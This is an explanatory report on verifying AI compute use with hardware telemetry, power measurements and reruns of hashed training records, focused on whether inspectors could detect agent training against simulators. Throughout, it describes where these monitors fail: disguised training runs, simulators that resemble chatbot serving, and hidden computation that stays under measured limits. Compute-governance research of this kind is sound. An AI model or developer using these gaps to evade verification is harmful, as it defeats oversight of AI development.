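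The hardware in these tests was far smaller than a frontier developer's. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion. The data-centre study used no measurements from a real facility. Its model of training power follows published characterisations, but the researchers had to devise their own model of power use during text generation and haven't checked it against real recordings.

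### No reinforcement learning in the tests

None of the four studies included reinforcement learning. Their training runs were ordinary supervised training or fine-tuning, sometimes disguised. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026), which tested a single chip, doesn't list reinforcement learning among its workloads either. How well these methods would detect an agent's training therefore has to be inferred.

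Measurements on individual chips would probably detect the update stage, since it has the same three phases as other training. Kimpson's monitor detected training episodes as short as five seconds in the middle of text generation. The data-centre method is less certain to work because it averages over five minutes. If updates filled only one of those minutes, most of the score would come from text generation, and the training cycle might not stand out.

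Distinguishing reinforcement learning from other training would be harder. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating the model, which could be a clue, but a company that regularly fine-tunes a model on the chips that serve its users would produce a similar pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and text generation may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge.

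None of these measurements is likely to show whether the model is learning to act over many turns, because training on single-turn maths problems also alternates between generating text and updating weights. With a real sandbox, pauses while commands run might reveal multi-turn training, but a simulator generates more text during that time.

A positive result from these detectors does not prove that a model is being trained. Kimpson's detector also flagged work unrelated to AI, and runs that performed every training step but discarded the updates, so an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the data-centre study, the researchers tested five loads that trained no model but had a similar cycle, including text-generation requests that arrived at regular intervals. Their classifiers labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time.

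### Could a meter recognise a simulator?

A simulator's work consists of reading the history and writing a response, much like that of a chatbot. No study has tried to distinguish the two. The available evidence suggests that none of these four methods could do it reliably:

- Rahman and Tajdari put all text generation in one class, and they didn't test a service with many simultaneous users.
- Gargiulo and Kulp's models only read prompts and never wrote replies.
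- Kimpson's declared work came from a single small model.
- The data-centre method looks for a training cycle, which a simulator doesn't have.

Running a simulator might still look different from serving users. User demand usually rises and falls over the day, while a simulator works steadily during rollouts and may stop during updates. The simulator also reads long histories and often writes short replies. But evaluating models or generating synthetic data in bulk would produce some of the same patterns, and both are normal parts of AI development.

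A simulator that rereads its history on every turn could also cause false alarms. Reading a long prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, as training does. When Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, the version designed to resist disguises labelled all prompt reading as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector using the first version might investigate a simulator for suspected training when it was only responding to another model.

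Kimpson's method has the best chance of detecting a simulator if the developer has declared only a few uses of its chips. The detector flagged all prompt reading when the reference recordings left it out. A simulator might look just as unfamiliar compared with a declared chatbot that receives short prompts. A large company, however, would declare many models and kinds of requests, and a simulator could easily resemble one of them.

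More detailed measurements can identify what kind of model is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but its measurements added at least 1,200% to the running time. Even identifying the model perfectly wouldn't reveal whether a person or an agent had prompted it.

### Rerunning declared work

An inspector who wants to know what the text was for needs records of the work and a way to verify them. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. They call such a data centre "a tall order". They designed the check mainly to show that nobody is doing a large pre-training run.

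*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more detailed version, in which equipment attached to the network captures evidence of individual computations. The operator has to commit to its records before learning which ones the inspector will choose, for example with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also favours evidence about individual workloads, arguing that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, reveal little about whether a developer is obeying specific rules.

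Applied to an agent that practises with a simulator, the check could work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves its records and gives the inspector their hashes. The records include prompts, rollouts, rewards and successive versions of the agent's weights.
2. The inspector chooses some of the records at random.
3. For a sampled turn, the inspector reruns the agent and the simulator and compares their text with the record.
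4. For a sampled update, the inspector starts from the saved weights, applies the recorded rollouts and rewards, and compares the result with the next saved version.

A small sample can be enough. If a share $p$ of the records is false and the inspector checks $n$ of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 1% of the records false and 300 checks, this is about 95%, assuming that a rerun always exposes a false record.

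This kind of check could answer all three questions about the work it covers. The repeated update shows that a model was trained and that rewards determined how its weights changed, while the rollout shows how many turns the agent took. But the inspector has to read the text as well as compare it with the rerun. If a developer described its simulator as a customer service, the rerun would still match because the model did generate that text.

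### What a simulator makes repeatable

Rollouts on live websites are hard to repeat. A shop may have changed its prices or removed the page since the agent visited. The inspector could give the agent the recorded pages, but would then have to trust the developer's recording. A container is easier to restore, although clock times and process numbers will differ.

The responses of a simulator run on the developer's own machines could be easier to reproduce than those of a real sandbox. Each response depends on the simulator's weights, its prompt, the history and the random numbers used to select each token. A program generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector with the seed and the other inputs could in principle reproduce the response. Training in simulation removes the evidence that sandboxes would leave, but it could leave records that are easier to check.

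To recompute the simulator's response, the developer must have saved everything that influenced it, including SynthAgent's list of past answers or DreamGym's store of past transitions as it stood at that turn. If an outside provider runs the simulator, the developer doesn't have the weights, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since then.

Numerical variation also makes it difficult to repeat a rollout exactly. Chips round the results of their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the type of chip or on which other requests the server is processing. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one is selected, and all the text after it may then be different. If this happened on average once in every 10,000 tokens, only about 37% of rollouts with 10,000 generated tokens would repeat exactly.

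The inspector could give the model the recorded text and check whether each token was a likely choice at that point, instead of generating the text again. A single mismatch would then not affect the rest of the comparison. This would also be faster, because a model can read many tokens at once. But any tolerance for numerical variation leaves some room for altered records.

### Computation that nobody declared

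Rerunning declared work can't reveal work that is missing from the records. The last step in Scher and Thiergart's approach is therefore to argue that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation. Power measurements could help limit that remaining time, because every operation uses energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total energy as

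$$E = r_{\text{dec}}\,C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\text{hid}} + E_0$$

where $C_{\text{dec}}$ and $C_{\text{hid}}$ are the declared and hidden numbers of operations, $r_{\text{dec}}$ and $r_{\text{hid}}$ are their energy costs per operation, and $E_0$ covers everything else, such as cooling. The inspector measures only $E$, and the cost per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings.

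Suppose a developer declares 100 units of computation, each of which could use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. If we ignore $E_0$, an energy reading of 150 could come from the declared work alone at the higher rate, or from 150 units of computation at the lower rate, 50 of them hidden. If a rerun shows that the declared work uses at most 1.05 units of energy per unit of computation, that work can account for a reading of at most 105, which leaves room for at most 5 hidden units.

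On Nvidia A100 chips, power measurements alone put the upper limit on hidden computation at 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This limit is deliberately cautious, but one schedule could hide at least 41%. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 5.9%.

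A limit of 5.9% might rule out a large pre-training run, but agent training can be much smaller. If the same percentage applied to a data centre with 10,000 chips, it would leave room for the equivalent of 590 chips. TRUSTEE trained its agent with eight chips and CM2 used 64, both without a sandbox for the agent's tools.
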